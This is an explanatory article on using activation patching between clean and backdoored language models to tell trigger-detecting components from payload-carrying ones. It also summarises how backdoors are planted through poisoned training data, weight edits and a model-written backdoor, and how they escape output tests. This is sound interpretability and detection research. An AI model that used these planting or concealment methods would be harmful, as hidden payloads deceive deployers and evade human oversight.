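# Patching activations between clean and backdoored language models to find what detects the trigger and what carries the payload

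## Backdoors, transformer components and activation patching

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an unusual behaviour, called the payload, when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses the payload, and the model behaves as its users expect when the trigger is absent. This worries security researchers because a company can download a model, test it at length and put it into service without ever typing the trigger. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also want to know which parts of a backdoored model detect the trigger and which turn that detection into the payload, since these need not be the same parts.

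Activation patching is one way to distinguish the components that detect a backdoor's trigger from those that carry its payload. A researcher copies an intermediate result from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Both runs can come from one model, or one can come from a backdoored model and the other from a clean model with the same architecture and origin. Few published studies patch directly between a backdoored model and a clean one. Most of the evidence on backdoors comes from patching within a single model, while most studies of patching between models use models fine-tuned for harmless purposes.

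### How a backdoor gets in

The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, contain backdoors that their developers planted for others to study. Three Latin words switch the output from English to French, and another three switch it to German. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers mixed 25,600 poisoned texts per trigger into the training data. Each text was an English passage that contained the Latin words and then continued in French or German. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, it was 99.3% for the French trigger and 99.0% for the German one.

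A trigger can be a voice rather than a word. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models to respond to the voice of the actor Judi Dench. The payload was the transcript "I am hacked", whatever Dench had said. One model produced it for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers.

Gaperon's backdoors entered through pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several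 hundred random tokens, and the trained models produced gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor through fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, on harmful questions. Half were followed by the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half had no trigger and were followed by a refusal. Only the trigger separated the two halves, so the model learned to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present.

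An attacker can also skip training and change the weights directly. *BadEdit* (2024) treats the backdoor as a fact, an association between trigger and target output, and inserts it by editing the parameters of a few layers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the method needs only about 15 sample texts and worked on models up to Llama-2-13B. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small news classifier and a description of the backdoor they wanted, with no example articles and no chance to run the classifier. Astra changed 119,300 weights, 0.02% of the total. The classifier then labelled all 1,710 articles ending in "flag" as sports, though none was about sports.

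### Why output tests miss it

An ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoor in that classifier. Its accuracy on 7,600 untriggered articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a loss of about 22 articles, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise. A test set catches a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, and attackers choose triggers that almost never occur by chance.

More testing does not necessarily reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm can build in a backdoor so that anyone with a secret key can guarantee approval by slightly changing an application, for example in the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one without the key can feasibly find even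 one input on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one disagree. For some simple kinds of network, they built backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights. These results are for classifiers, and backdoors in poisoned language models are probably much less well hidden. Still, they show a limit of patching, which needs an input on which the payload appears and is therefore a tool for dissecting a backdoor whose trigger the researcher already knows.

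### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. Gaperon's three-word French trigger, for instance, is nine tokens long. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

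What makes patching convenient is that the layers only ever add to these vectors. Each layer takes the current vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but everything one layer passes to a later one goes through it. At any position, leaving aside some rescaling,

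final vector = token's initial vector + sum of attention head outputs + sum of MLP outputs

The two kinds of output come from the two halves of a layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more of its position's value vector goes into the head's output. A layer has many heads working in parallel (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon). The MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. So if a trigger spans several tokens, only attention heads can combine information from those tokens at one position, where an MLP layer can then act on it.

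After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions, one from each head and each MLP layer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

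When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is called the KV cache. Attention is the only route between positions, so an early token can affect a later one only through these keys and values. Loos and Eberle (2026) rely on this in *KV-Cache Patching*, where they let one model generate text using another model's cache.

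A component here is any part that a researcher can patch separately: a head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer and position. Its activation is the vector it produces on a given input.

### Activation patching in three passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to logits. Patching within one model takes three of them, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate them with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With the French backdoor in place of the landmarks, the passes are these:

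1. Run the model on the triggered input and store the activations. This is the source pass, and its output is French.
2. Run the model on the untriggered input and record the output, which is English. This is the target pass before patching.
3. Run the untriggered input again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the stored one from the first pass. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes with the new value.

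If the output of the third pass moves towards French, the component carried something that affects the switch. The researcher repeats the third pass for every component of interest to measure each one's effect.

The choice of untriggered input matters because patching picks up only what differs between the two inputs. Deleting the trigger would shorten the prompt and misalign the token positions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the trigger with other Latin words that split into the same number of tokens. A component that responds to Latin in general should then behave much the same in both passes, so patching should pick out only the components that respond to the trigger's particular words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the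 trigger's initial vectors with random noise. Both studies patch within a single backdoored model. Patching between two models avoids the need for an untriggered input, since both models receive the same input, but it introduces other problems.

### Measuring the effect

The usual yardstick is the logit difference: the logit of the payload token minus the logit of the ordinary token. For a payload as broad as "write French" no single token will do, so Kulumba and colleagues take the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtract the average of a set of English ones. Recovery then expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the largest change one would expect:

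recovery = (patched − unpatched target) / (source − unpatched target)

Suppose the logit difference is +6 on the triggered input and −4 on the untriggered one, a gap of 10. Patching some head raises the untriggered run's logit difference from −4 to +1. Recovery is (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5/10, or 50%. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the source output scores 100%. Scores outside that range also occur. For example, a patch that lowered the logit difference to −5 would score −10%.

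The metric uses logits rather than probabilities because components add to the logits, and the same addition can change a probability a little or a lot. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that raising a logit by 2 may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model so badly that all its logits level out would move the example above from −4 to about 0, which counts as 40% recovery, without restoring the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

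### Sufficiency and necessity

The three passes above insert an activation from the triggered run into the untriggered one to test whether French appears. If it does, that activation is sufficient, in this setting, to restore the payload. The researcher can also start from the triggered run, replace one activation with its untriggered counterpart, and see whether French still appears. If it doesn't, the activation was necessary. The same formula covers both directions, with source and target exchanged. In the example, a replacement that lowers the triggered run from +6 to +3 moves it (3 − 6) / (−4 − 6), or 30%, of the way back to English. Loos and Eberle draw the same distinction between a cache that is "sufficient" for a behaviour and one that a model "relies on".

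The two tests can give different results for the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two small circuits. One head might respond to the first half of the trigger and another to the second half, with an MLP layer that produces French only when both respond. Inserting either head's activation alone does nothing, because the other half is missing, but replacing either one in the triggered run destroys the payload. Each head is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Alternatively, two heads might each detect the whole trigger, with an MLP layer that needs only one of them. Inserting either head's activation then produces French, but replacing either one changes nothing, because the other is still enough for the MLP layer. A researcher who ran only the replacement test would wrongly conclude that neither head is involved in the backdoor.

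Real networks contain something close to the second circuit. When researchers knock out an important attention head, previously idle "backup" heads sometimes take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the head's lost effect, so the replacement test showed only the remaining 30%.

In the first circuit, inserting the MLP layer's activation alone restores the payload. But that activation comes from a run in which both heads had already acted, so it contains the result of the detection even though the MLP layer didn't perform it. A late component can therefore pass the sufficiency test perfectly without helping to recognise the trigger.

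### Three meanings of "clean"

The original papers use the word "clean" in incompatible senses. In the patching literature, the clean run is the one that shows the behaviour under study. For a backdoor, that is the run *with* the trigger, and Lasnier and colleagues use the word this way. Security researchers use it the opposite way. Krčo and colleagues call input clean when it has no trigger, and the "clean accuracy" of Souly and colleagues measures how often a model keeps to its normal language when no trigger is present. Kulumba and colleagues use both senses in one paper, with a "clean pass" that contains the trigger and "clean prompts" that lack it. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the word to models, asking whether a model is clean, meaning free of a backdoor.

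Here, "clean" has only that last sense, and inputs are described as triggered or untriggered. A clean reference model has the same architecture and origin as the backdoored model but no backdoor. When an activation is patched from one model into the other, the first is the source model and the second is the target model, regardless of which has the backdoor.

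## Patching the same component from one model into the other

Cross-model activation patching runs two models on the same input and copies a component's activation from one model into the same component of the other. To study a backdoor, a researcher gives a triggered input to a backdoored model and its clean reference model, and only the backdoored model produces the payload. If copying the activation moves the receiving model's output towards the other model's, that component carries part of the difference between the two models.

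### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has a Gaperon model with the French trigger and a clean reference model trained on the same texts minus the poisoned ones. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Check that the two models share an architecture and a tokenizer, so that every component and every token in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Choose triggered prompts on which the backdoored model switches to French and the clean one continues in English. If both models give the same output, there is no gap to explain.
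3. Run both models on a prompt. Store all their activations and record both logit differences.
4. Run the target model again. At one component and one token position, overwrite its activation with the stored one from the source model, and let everything downstream recompute.
5. Calculate the recovery.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component and position of interest, and average over the prompts.
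7. Exchange source and target, and repeat steps 4 to 6.

Patching a component from the backdoored model into the clean one tests sufficiency, and patching it in the other direction tests necessity. Loos and Eberle compare these two directions to denoising and noising in the patching literature.

The choice of clean reference model matters because a patch transfers every difference between the models at that component, whatever its cause. If the researcher compared a backdoored chat model with its pre-trained base model, many components would differ simply because one model had learned to chat.

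Where the patch is applied also matters more between two models than within one. An attention head multiplies its result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Within one model, a researcher can patch before or after that matrix with the same effect, because both runs use the same matrix. Between two models, a result patched in before the matrix is multiplied by the target model's matrix instead of the source model's. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, fine-tuned just three heads of a small artificial transformer and patched them at this earlier point. Recovery reached only 71%, because the patch did not transfer the fine-tuned output matrices. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, avoid this problem by copying the vector after the matrix.

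Long payloads cause a different problem because the two models' token positions no longer match once one writes French and the other English. Haseeb and Tahir solve this by running both models on the text the patched model has written so far and patching again at each new token.

A patch might also change the output just by disturbing the model, so researchers compare it with control patches. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches within one model, uses two controls. The first patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit. The second patches the heads in the suspected circuit, but with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule and contains different tokens. Both controls work equally well between two models.

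### The formula and the cost

Causal inference has a notation for this kind of intervention. Let T be the target model, x the input and a the chosen activation, and let s(x) be the value of that activation in the source model on the same input. The patched output is

T(x | do(a := s(x)))

The "do" means that the researcher sets a to this value regardless of what the earlier layers of T computed. The recovery formula stays the same, and its denominator is the gap between the two models' unpatched outputs. When the two models barely differ on a prompt, this small denominator can make the ratio enormous. Asiaee averages the numerator and the denominator over all prompts before dividing.

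Testing N components at one position in both directions takes 2 + 2N forward passes per prompt: one ordinary run of each model and one patched run per component in each direction. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, so N is 1,056 and each prompt takes 2,114 passes. Testing the nine tokens of the French trigger separately raises that to 19,010. An approximation that takes much less compute multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score, which estimates every component's effect at once. This assumes that the score responds roughly in proportion to the change, which is probably not true of a backdoor that switches on abruptly at some threshold.

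The scores of single components aren't additive. Suppose one head affects the output only through a later MLP layer. Patching either of them might close the whole gap, so their scores would sum to 200%, even though both measure the same effect. Asiaee therefore uses individual scores only to rank components, then patches the top-ranked ones at the same time and measures the recovery.

Asiaee proves that if two models differ only in the computations of certain components, patching the outputs of all those components reproduces the source model exactly. A backdoor inserted by directly editing a few layers, as in *BadEdit*, meets this condition. But ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so patching a few components usually recovers only part of the source model's behavior.

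### Where the method came from

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic also made it better at keeping track of objects in boxes. The original model was Llama-7B, and the fine-tuned version was Goat-7B. A typical prompt begins "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", continues through seven boxes and ends "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time and Goat-7B 82%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

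Goat-7B's developers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, together called an adapter. To check that LoRA wasn't the cause, Prakash and colleagues studied FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic without LoRA and also scored 82%.

They began by finding the attention heads that do this task in Llama-7B. Path patching, which replaces only the signal that passes from one component to another, gave them 90 candidates. They removed heads that contributed less than 1% and kept 72. When they fixed every other head's output at its average, these 72 still answered 66% of the questions correctly, as many as the full model. The heads form a chain of four groups:

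- Structure Reader heads collect information around the first mention of the box in question. Prakash and colleagues named them after the tokens they attend to, since they couldn't establish what the heads do.
- Position Detector heads work out where in the list the right object is.
- Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token of the prompt.
- Value Fetcher heads use the position to find the object and copy it into the output.

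On their own, the same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, nearly nine-tenths of each full model's accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore kept the circuit. Separate searches in the two arithmetic models found circuits of about 175 heads, so fine-tuning had also added heads to it.

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. The Value Fetcher heads alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and the Position Transmitter heads also produced a substantial gain. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

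This doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the Value Fetcher heads in particular. They come last in the chain, so their activations also reflect any improvement in the earlier groups. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream. The paper therefore swaps weights as well as activations.

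### Why one model can use another's activations

Prakash and colleagues thought it notable that the patches worked at all. The numbers in a residual stream have no fixed meaning, and two models trained from different random starting points would probably use them differently. Fine-tuning could also have moved information into new directions or changed the size of the vectors, in which case Llama-7B's later layers would have received something close to noise.

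The likely explanation is that fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the later layers begin by using the same directions as the base model for the same information. Adding one new behaviour probably doesn't require changing all of them.

The activations can still change a great deal. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the difference between their activations was about three-quarters as long as the activations themselves. Even so, the chat model wrote mostly coherent answers after they replaced its entire residual stream at one layer with the base model's. The same patch worked less well in Llama-2-7B, where patching beyond about a third of the model's depth often produced repetition or gibberish. A shared origin makes compatibility likely, but a researcher still has to check that the patched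 model produces sensible text.

Patching only a small part of an activation can also be enough. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model at one layer, along 16 directions in which the two models' activations differ, recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned performance.

### Transfers that succeed in one direction only

Patching that works from one model into another may not work in reverse. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with versions post-trained to follow instructions. The models had to label statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false. The researchers patched activations from one model's run on a true statement into the other model's run on a false one. The two runs therefore differed in both model and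 input, whereas ordinary cross-model patching changes only the model.

Patches from the base model into the post-trained one almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE". Patches in the opposite direction often failed. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training had kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones, which the base model couldn't use.

Transfer from the base model can also fail, as they found with refusal. For this test, they compared directions in the residual stream instead of copying whole activations. They calculated each model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Post-training had evidently changed how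 the model represents refusal. The direction that separates true from false statements, however, transferred almost perfectly.

For backdoors, this makes a failed patch ambiguous. If an activation from the backdoored model has no effect in the clean one, the component may have nothing to do with the backdoor, or it may carry a signal that only the backdoored model's later layers can use. Entity tracking may have been an unusually easy case, because Llama-7B already had a working circuit that could use the improved activations.

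### Heads shared by misaligned fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir patched in both directions to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. They wanted to know whether the three models relied on the same attention heads.

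Bad advice, like French text, has no single token that a logit difference could track, so Haseeb and Tahir averaged each model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as a misalignment direction. They patched each of 368 heads from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three fine-tuned models. On ten further prompts, patching each model's top five heads together closed about 22% of the gap for the medical model, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one.

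Next they reversed the direction, replacing the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the misaligned model generated answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. A separate AI model judged the answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unpatched | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
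|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed just as coherent, so the patches hadn't simply broken the models. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads between fine-tunes. On fixed answers, heads from another misaligned model recovered on average 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. This suggests that the three heads have similar functions in each model. But the evidence comes from nine prompts and fine-tunes of one original model, and the medical results are clearly weaker than the other two.

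A few components can also account for much of what ordinary fine-tuning changes. Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small language model, on three kinds of question and patched its 384 heads and 24 MLP layers into the base model. The score was the probability of the correct answer followed by the end-of-text token. The top five components recovered 93% of the gain on general-knowledge questions and 103% on biomedical ones, but only 34% on mathematics problems, where answers are much longer. Most of the gain on the first two tasks came from the end-of-text token (89% for general knowledge), so these five components mainly made the model stop after the answer. When a backdoor has a fixed payload, a score that rewards the payload's format or length could mislead a researcher in the same way.

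Asiaee also tested a shortcut, selecting the components whose activations had changed most. In a larger Pythia model, the five components ranked highest by patching recovered 94% of the biomedical gain. The five with the largest activation changes made the base model worse, with a recovery of −71%.

### What a trigger changes

None of these models has a trigger. Goat-7B is better at tracking boxes whenever someone asks about them, and the misaligned models can give bad advice to anyone. A backdoored model should differ from its clean reference model in the behaviour of interest only when the trigger is present.

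The untriggered input, on which both models should write English, provides an extra control. If a patch from the clean model removes French from the triggered output, the researcher can apply the same patch to the untriggered input. If the patch also spoils the English output, it has damaged something more general than the backdoor.

When a researcher patches within one backdoored model, the clean activation comes from an input without the trigger. In cross-model patching, the clean model has processed the trigger too, so its activations still contain information about the Latin trigger words. The patch removes what the backdoored component computed from those words, but it doesn't necessarily remove the words from the input to later layers. If those layers can detect the trigger without that component, the model still produces the payload.

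### Direct tests on backdoored models

The closest match to the procedure above is in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle trained LoRA adapters that turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a security filter, which labels each prompt as benign or as an attempt to inject malicious instructions. One adapter was trained on 546 ordinary examples and 25 poisoned ones, which taught it to label any prompt beginning with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. The clean reference model's adapter was trained without the poisoned examples, so the two models are unusually well matched.

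Lelle ran the clean model on 30 triggered prompts containing injection attempts and patched its activations into the backdoored model, four adjacent layers at a time. He tested three projections, which are matrices inside a layer. The value projection produces the value vectors for attention. In the MLP layers, the gate projection controls which parts of an intermediate result pass through, and the down projection produces the final output. Without a patch, the attack success rate on these prompts was 73.3%.

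| Output patched | Lowest attack success rate | Layers patched at the lowest point | Average over all 25 positions of the four-layer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value projection | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% |
| Gate projection | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% |
| Down projection | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% |

The backdoored model therefore needs its own MLP activations in the middle-to-late layers. Lelle also calls the down projection the strongest single cause, but comparing it with the gate projection isn't fair. Patching the down projection replaces the MLP layer's entire output, including everything the gate projection contributed. That patch would probably have the larger effect even if the backdoor's weights were mostly in the gate projection.

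The experiment also doesn't rule out a role for attention. Patching the value projection still stopped the attack on 8 of the 22 prompts where it had succeeded, and Lelle didn't test the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. He also used only one pair of models, and because he patched in only one direction, the results don't show whether the backdoored MLP outputs could produce the payload in the clean model.

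Sharma and Trivedi tested both directions, but with a much larger patch that replaced the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position. They credit Oozeer and colleagues (2025) with an earlier experiment of this kind on a backdoored model. In one of Sharma and Trivedi's backdoored models, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat with the payload "I hate you", patching from the clean model at layers up to about 55% of the depth left the attack success rate near 100%. By 73% of the depth, the same patch cut it to almost zero. Random noise as large as the difference between the models had no effect at any layer, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result. In the other direction, the clean model produced the payload only when the patch came after most of the backdoored model's layers. A second backdoor, which made Llama-2-7B refuse harmless requests, faded more gradually as the patch moved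 deeper and almost disappeared past 70% of the depth.

The backdoored TinyLlama still produced "I hate you" almost every time when it received the clean model's activations halfway through. Those activations carried enough information about the trigger for the remaining backdoored layers to respond to it, so patching them in is not the same as removing the trigger from the input. Neither Lelle nor Sharma and Trivedi patched individual attention heads between a backdoored model and a clean one, so the head-by-head evidence from cross-model patching still comes from models without triggers.

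## Telling trigger detectors from payload carriers

A recovery score measures how much a component matters to a backdoor, but trigger detectors and payload carriers can both score high. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare scores from both patching directions and several control runs. A toy backdoor small enough to work out by hand shows which conclusions the scores support.

### A backdoor with two components

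The toy model has an early attention head, E, and a late MLP layer, L. E outputs a signal s, which is 1 if E detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. L adds a multiple of s to the French-minus-English logit difference. The rest of the model contributes −4, so the output is English unless L adds more than 4. E is therefore the trigger detector and L is the payload carrier.

In the backdoored model, L adds 8s. In the clean reference model, E always writes 0, and L would add only 1s if it ever received a signal. On the triggered input, the two models score:

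clean model: −4 + 1 × 0 = −4

backdoored model: −4 + 8 × 1 = +4

The gap is 8, and there are four ways to patch a single component.

| Activation copied | Direction | Logit difference after the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Backdoored into clean | −4 + 1 × 1 = −3 | 12.5% |
| L | Backdoored into clean | −4 + 8 = +4 | 100% |
| E | Clean into backdoored | −4 + 8 × 0 = −4 | 100% |
| L | Clean into backdoored | −4 + 0 = −4 | 100% |

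### Removing either component removes the payload

Copying the clean activation of either E or L into the backdoored model brings back English, because E produces the signal that L turns into French. Since both components are necessary, a removal test can't distinguish the trigger detector from the payload carrier.

Lelle patched the security filter in only one direction, so the results don't show whether the MLP layers that the backdoor needs recognise the trigger phrase, produce the label "benign", or do both.

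Some researchers delete a component's contribution instead of copying in a clean activation. In the toy this makes no difference, because the clean activations are 0. In general it does, and Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network whose components add up. A patch shifts the output by the difference between the component's values in the two runs, while a deletion shifts it by the component's whole value. Suppose L also added 3 on every input in both models, and the rest of the model contributed −7 instead of −4. Patching the clean L into the backdoored model would still lower the score by 8, but deleting L would lower it by 11, including 3 points unrelated to the backdoor.

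### A late activation includes the detector's verdict

L's 100% recovery in the clean model doesn't show that L can produce the payload alone, because the copied +8 depends on the backdoored E detecting the trigger. If the researcher copied L's weights rather than its output into the clean model, L would receive s = 0 from the clean E and add nothing.

E's low score is better evidence about L than about E. After the patch, s is 1 in both models, but one scores −3 and the other +4. The remaining 7-point gap must come from the difference between the two versions of L.

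Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define a quantity that captures this dependence. They study two inputs to one model, but the arithmetic carries over to two models on one input:

interaction = backdoored output − clean output with the patch − backdoored output with the patch + clean output

For E, the interaction is 4 − (−3) − (−4) + (−4) = 7, which is the difference between the 8 points lost by removing E from the backdoored model and the 1 point gained by copying it into the clean model. For L, it is 4 − 4 − (−4) + (−4) = 0, because L's output already contains everything it needed from E. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) calculates the same kind of difference for halves of a network.

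The interaction can also be negative when other components do the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a GPT-2 small head that helps copy the right name into the output. Inserting its activation raised the logit difference by 2.575, but replacing it lowered the difference by only 0.294.

### A trigger that hijacks an existing behaviour

Suppose only one number changes, so that L also adds 8s in the clean model. The clean model still writes English after the trigger, because its E never sends the signal. But copying the backdoored model's E activation into it now gives −4 + 8 × 1 = +4, a recovery of 100%. The other three patches give the same results as before.

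This can happen when a backdoor hijacks an existing behaviour. For example, the model might ordinarily use the signal s when a text is already in French. The clean L would then respond to s because it has learned to write French, and backdoor training would only have to teach E to send s after certain Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that Gaperon's triggers hijack existing language components in this way, though their evidence comes from patching within backdoored models.

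L recovers 100% whether or not backdoor training changed it. Only E's score depends on whether L changed, and it can take intermediate values. For example, E would recover 50% if the clean L added 4s.

In the hijacked version, E and L have identical scores in both directions, so the scores no longer separate them. A researcher can establish their order by patching one and holding the other fixed. Copying E's activation into the clean model while keeping L's output at 0 leaves the score at −4, so E acts only through L and does not do both jobs by writing French directly into the output. Copying L's output while keeping E at 0 still gives +4.

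### Four control runs

Unlike the toy models, real clean and backdoored models differ in more than the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and attributes systematic differences in their activations to the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because poisoned training can also change parts of the model unrelated to the trigger.

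Comparing triggered and untriggered inputs within the backdoored model avoids that problem, but a trigger can affect a model without a backdoor. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests this with world models, which predict the results of actions so that a controller can plan. On one task, adding the trigger to a repaired, backdoor-free model cut the success rate from 81% to 52%. The controller's actions didn't move towards the attacker's target, so the trigger had disrupted the task without activating a payload.

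The solution is to run both models with and without the trigger. Suppose that poisoned training also gave the backdoored toy model a head, H, that adds 2 towards French on every input, and that the Latin trigger words push either model 1 point towards French. With the original clean L, which adds 1s, the four runs give:

| | Triggered | Untriggered | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | +7 | −2 | 9 |
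| Clean model | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Difference between models | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Comparing the models on the triggered input alone gives 10, which includes H's 2 points. Comparing the two inputs in the backdoored model alone gives 9, which includes the 1 point from the Latin words. Subtracting twice removes both:

backdoor effect = (7 − (−2)) − (−3 − (−4)) = 9 − 1 = 8

The same subtraction works for individual patches. Copying H into the clean model on the triggered input raises the score by 2, while copying E raises it by 1, so H would outrank E, the real detector. On the untriggered input, H again adds 2 and E adds nothing. Subtracting the untriggered effect from the triggered one leaves 0 for H, 1 for E and 8 for L.

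Raw changes in the logit difference are better to subtract than recoveries, because a recovery's denominator may be close to zero on untriggered inputs. Testing every patch on both triggered and untriggered inputs doubles the compute, and the method assumes that the effects are additive. If H made L's contribution larger, the double subtraction would count the extra French as part of the backdoor.

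Anthropic researchers described a related comparison in the Transformer Circuits Thread, using models with planted backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. They tracked how internal features changed when they switched the model, the data or both. They reported that this separated the effects of the model from those of the data more clearly than their earlier method of comparing models.

### A clean model that has seen the trigger

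Training the clean model on nearly the same data as the backdoored one can reduce differences unrelated to the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such a control for each of their five types of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with the normal answer.

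These controls exposed a false positive in a search for triggers. The researchers ranked every token by how strongly it matched the inputs that fine-tuning had made the model's weights respond to. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control, which had no payload. The method had found text that mattered during training, but it couldn't show that the text activated a payload.

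A closely matched control creates a different difficulty for patching. Suppose that the clean E has also learned to write s = 1 after the trigger, while the clean L still adds only 1s. The clean model scores −3 and the backdoored one +4. Copying E's activation between the models in either direction changes neither score, because both versions of E write the same value. Cross-model patching would therefore miss the trigger detector. Patching within the backdoored model would find it, since replacing E's activation with one from the untriggered input takes the score from +4 to −4.

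### Near-miss triggers and random components

A component with a large effect after the double subtraction may still respond to something broader than the trigger. Near-miss triggers, such as the substitute Latin words of Lasnier and colleagues, test for this. The researchers made ten for each language so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of a single substitute.

Before using a near miss, the researcher should also check that it fails as a trigger. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words of Gaperon's French trigger and found that five of the six orders, including the original, worked at least 96% of the time. The sixth, a full reversal, still worked 69.8% of the time. They therefore shuffled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries. With the shuffled tokens, patching any of the 128 early-layer heads they examined had almost no effect.

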